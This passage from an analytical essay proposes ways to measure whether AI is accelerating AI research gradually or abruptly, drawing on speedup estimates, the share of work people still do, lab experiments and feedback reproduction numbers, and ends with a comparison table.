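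A series of measurements could also avoid relying on staff opinion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports on 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Language models estimated how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' working days had merged changes estimated at more than 24 hours of work, up from 2% a year earlier. The estimates could be wrong, and a change merged on one day may have taken several days to write. But anyone can repeat the method every quarter on public data, and the full distribution of days would show whether growth is speeding up.

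### The share of work that people still do

Speedups are a delayed and noisy sign of the human share, so measuring the share itself would be better. Instead, companies often test whether AI can do a whole research project alone. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that this test is a poor measure of how fast a laboratory is accelerating, because a laboratory can train models to take over separate tasks that use up its researchers' time.

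Anthropic's index of the research that Claude leads is the closest thing to a direct measurement. Between February and August 2026, the share led by people fell from about 99% to 74%, a drop of about 25 percentage points, or a quarter. The table extends the index by repeating either the 25-point drop or the one-quarter drop every six months, again assuming that the work Claude leads takes no time.

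| Date | Claude leads, if the human share keeps falling by 25 points | Speedup | Claude leads, if it keeps falling by a quarter | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | 51% | 2.0 | 45% | 1.8 |
| August 2027 | 76% | 4.2 | 59% | 2.4 |
| February 2028 | 100% | no limit | 69% | 3.2 |

The February 2027 figures for gradual and abrupt acceleration are too close to tell apart, given that Claude does the rating. A reading for August 2027 should distinguish the two paths, and that reading would be more convincing if Anthropic had people rate a sample of the tasks.

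Outsiders need a list of tasks to check such an index. Epoch AI published a first attempt in June 2026, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. It used its own judgement to score how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5, and asked for corrections. Repeating the scoring every few months would show whether automation is spreading to new tasks or only deepening where it already exists. According to *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, modest gains on a steadily growing range of tasks would mean that the obstacles the essay describes are not holding progress back. If the gains are large but stay within the same tasks, or if people have to supervise as much as before, the AI 2027 forecast was too optimistic.

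*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies could track. The one that comes closest to measuring the share of research work that people still do is a record of how researchers spend their time, which software would collect automatically. If the hours they once spent on code move to a few kinds of work, those tasks are holding back the rest. Chan and colleagues think it would be easier to report headcount, the division of compute between activities, and compute as a share of research spending. Compute's share of spending may rise because AI is replacing researchers, but it also rises when a company buys more chips. Headcount is a slow signal because, as Toner and colleagues point out, a company could sideline its researchers before it changed whom it hires.

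Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together because each has weaknesses. They also suggest that companies report commercially sensitive metrics to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect secrets, but they could hide an abrupt acceleration at a single company.

### Whether the hardest tasks follow the easy ones

How quickly the human share of the work falls depends on how long AI takes to move from easy tasks to hard ones. Toner and colleagues divide AI research into a ladder of four rungs: engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas, and setting strategy. Suppose each rung is a quarter of the work and AI has just mastered engineering. The speedup is then 1.33 now, and if AI masters the next rung in a year, it rises to 2. If the last two rungs also take a year each, the speedup reaches 4 after two years and has no limit after three.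 If they take two and four years instead, it reaches 4 only in year three and stays there until year seven.

Acceleration is therefore abrupt if the delay between rungs stays fixed, and gradual if the delay lengthens. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how long AI takes to climb the lower rungs, because data on the top rung may not appear until shortly before full automation.

OpenAI's success rates allow a crude version of this test on task length. If we draw straight lines between the rates for March and October 2026, agents reached 23% success on four-to-eight-hour tasks about three months after they did on two-to-four-hour tasks. The delay was also about three months at 35% success. The delay was therefore constant, but the data cover only one doubling of task length and two dates. Tasks of a week or a month would be a better test, and changes in OpenAI's mix of tasks could affect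 the result.

Length is also only one kind of difficulty. According to AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research judgement in preliminary results from P-Zero Research. If this held for research in general, AI would have reached the third rung soon after the second. But the test used problems with checkable answers, and choosing a direction for a laboratory rarely has one.

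As AI takes over research tasks, progress might keep requiring new kinds of human work. A laboratory could detect this by recording which tasks its researchers do now that nobody did a year ago. If new human tasks appear as fast as AI takes over old ones, the human share of useful work stays high and the acceleration stays gradual, however quickly AI improves at any fixed list of tasks.

### Experiments inside a laboratory

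Even full automation might not bring an abrupt acceleration if a laboratory ran short of chips. OpenAI says compute may matter more as other limits ease. Cunningham and colleagues proposed an experiment that would test this by varying labour and compute between teams.

This experiment becomes more informative as AI improves. With equal weights on labour and compute, and before AI has changed anything, doubling research labour raises output by 41% if the elasticity of substitution is 1 and by 33% if it is 0.5. Few experiments could detect that difference. Once researcher uplift reaches 4, doubling labour again adds 41% at an elasticity of 1 but only 11% at 0.5, while doubling the chips adds 41% at 1 and 67% at 0.5. A laboratory whose uplift is now around 3 or 4 could learn much more from the comparison than it could have in 2024.

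The company would need to measure the effect of adding agents separately from the effect of improving them. Philip Trammell of Epoch AI disputes the assumption in standard models that every doubling of the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. He argues that it fails because people or agents have to divide the work and combine the results. If he is right, extra copies of an agent would soon add little even with unlimited chips, while faster or more skilful agents might continue to help.

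A second kind of experiment would directly measure how much AI helps by denying it to randomly chosen teams. Chan and colleagues recommend comparing people working alone, AI working alone, and people working with AI. The difference between the last two groups' results shows how much people still contribute. In a gradual acceleration, that difference should shrink slowly over several generations of models. If it vanished within one or two generations, full automation would be close.

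Such comparisons are hard to run. In METR's follow-up trial, developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. A laboratory could reduce this problem by keeping some teams on the previous model for a few weeks while others use the newest one. Companies often give staff new models before release, so they could repeat the experiment with each model and compare the gains to see whether each new model helps more than the last. The design would miss gains that spread between teams, and a company racing its competitors might refuse to slow any team down.

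### Whether each model speeds up the next

Burtsev measures the strength of the feedback with a reproduction number, which is the product of two quantities divided by a third. The first is how much a gain in AI's research skill could raise research productivity. The second is the fraction of that gain that survives review, testing and training to reach the next model. The third is how quickly research gets harder as models improve.

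For example, suppose that one more point on a capability index could raise research productivity by 12%, that two thirds of this gain gets through to the next model, and that each point makes further progress 6% harder. The gain that gets through is then 8%, about 1.33 times the added difficulty, so each gain leads to a larger one. If a backlog of code review cuts the share that gets through to one third, the ratio falls to 0.67 and each gain leads to a smaller one, although the model is no worse.

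Burtsev writes that existing evidence does not separate these quantities. For a rough estimate of the reproduction number, we can divide the 9% implied by Anthropic's staff reports by the closely related 15% threshold from Cunningham and colleagues, which gives about 0.6. The alternative thresholds would put it anywhere from 0.3 to 1.3, and the staff reports are probably too high.

In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, the reproduction number rises modestly above 1 and drops back well before AI reaches broad human-level ability, and going from that level to far greater ability takes about 12 years. In another, with feedback five times as strong, it takes less than half a year. A reproduction number that climbs from one generation of models to the next while the time between generations shrinks would be stronger evidence of abrupt acceleration than a modest rise above 1.

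Measuring a single company could miss feedback between companies, which read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's tools. If two companies each had a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each passed on gains to the other at a rate of 0.4, their combined reproduction number would be 1.1.

Another sign is the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells. Toner and colleagues expect a company that gains a lot from AI research to keep its best model to itself for longer. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. The Epoch Capabilities Index was rising by about 15 points a year, so six weeks of progress came to under 2 points. At ten times that pace, it would be about 17. Reports of the gap should therefore give it in index points as well as weeks.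 They should also give the reasons for any delay, since a company may hold back a model because it is unsafe or too expensive to run.

### The predictions side by side

| Observation | Gradual acceleration | Abrupt acceleration | Present reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup, measured repeatedly in the same way | Ratio between readings settles at a steady value | Ratio keeps rising | No consistent series; Anthropic's polls gave 4, 6 and 12 in 2026, with different questions |
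| Human share of the work, weighted by time before AI | Falls by a similar fraction each period | Falls by a similar number of points, to zero | About 99% in February 2026 and 74% in August at Anthropic, by Claude's own ratings |
| Delay between AI's success on easy and hard tasks | Lengthens as tasks get harder | Stays fixed or shrinks | About three months for one doubling of task length at OpenAI |
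| Extra AI labour compared with extra compute | Labour adds less and less, chips add more | Labour keeps adding about as much | No results with the experiment that Cunningham and colleagues proposed |
| Teams randomly denied AI | Loss from going without grows by a similar proportion with each model | Loss grows faster with each model | Task speedups of 1.04 and 1.22 in METR's late-2025 trial, outside AI companies and probably too low |
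| Internal models compared with public ones | Lead stays similar in index points | Lead widens quickly | Six weeks, or under 2 points, for Mythos Preview |
| Reproduction number of the feedback | Stays near or below 1 | Climbs well above 1 over successive models | Roughly 0.3 to 1.3, from staff reports that are probably too high |
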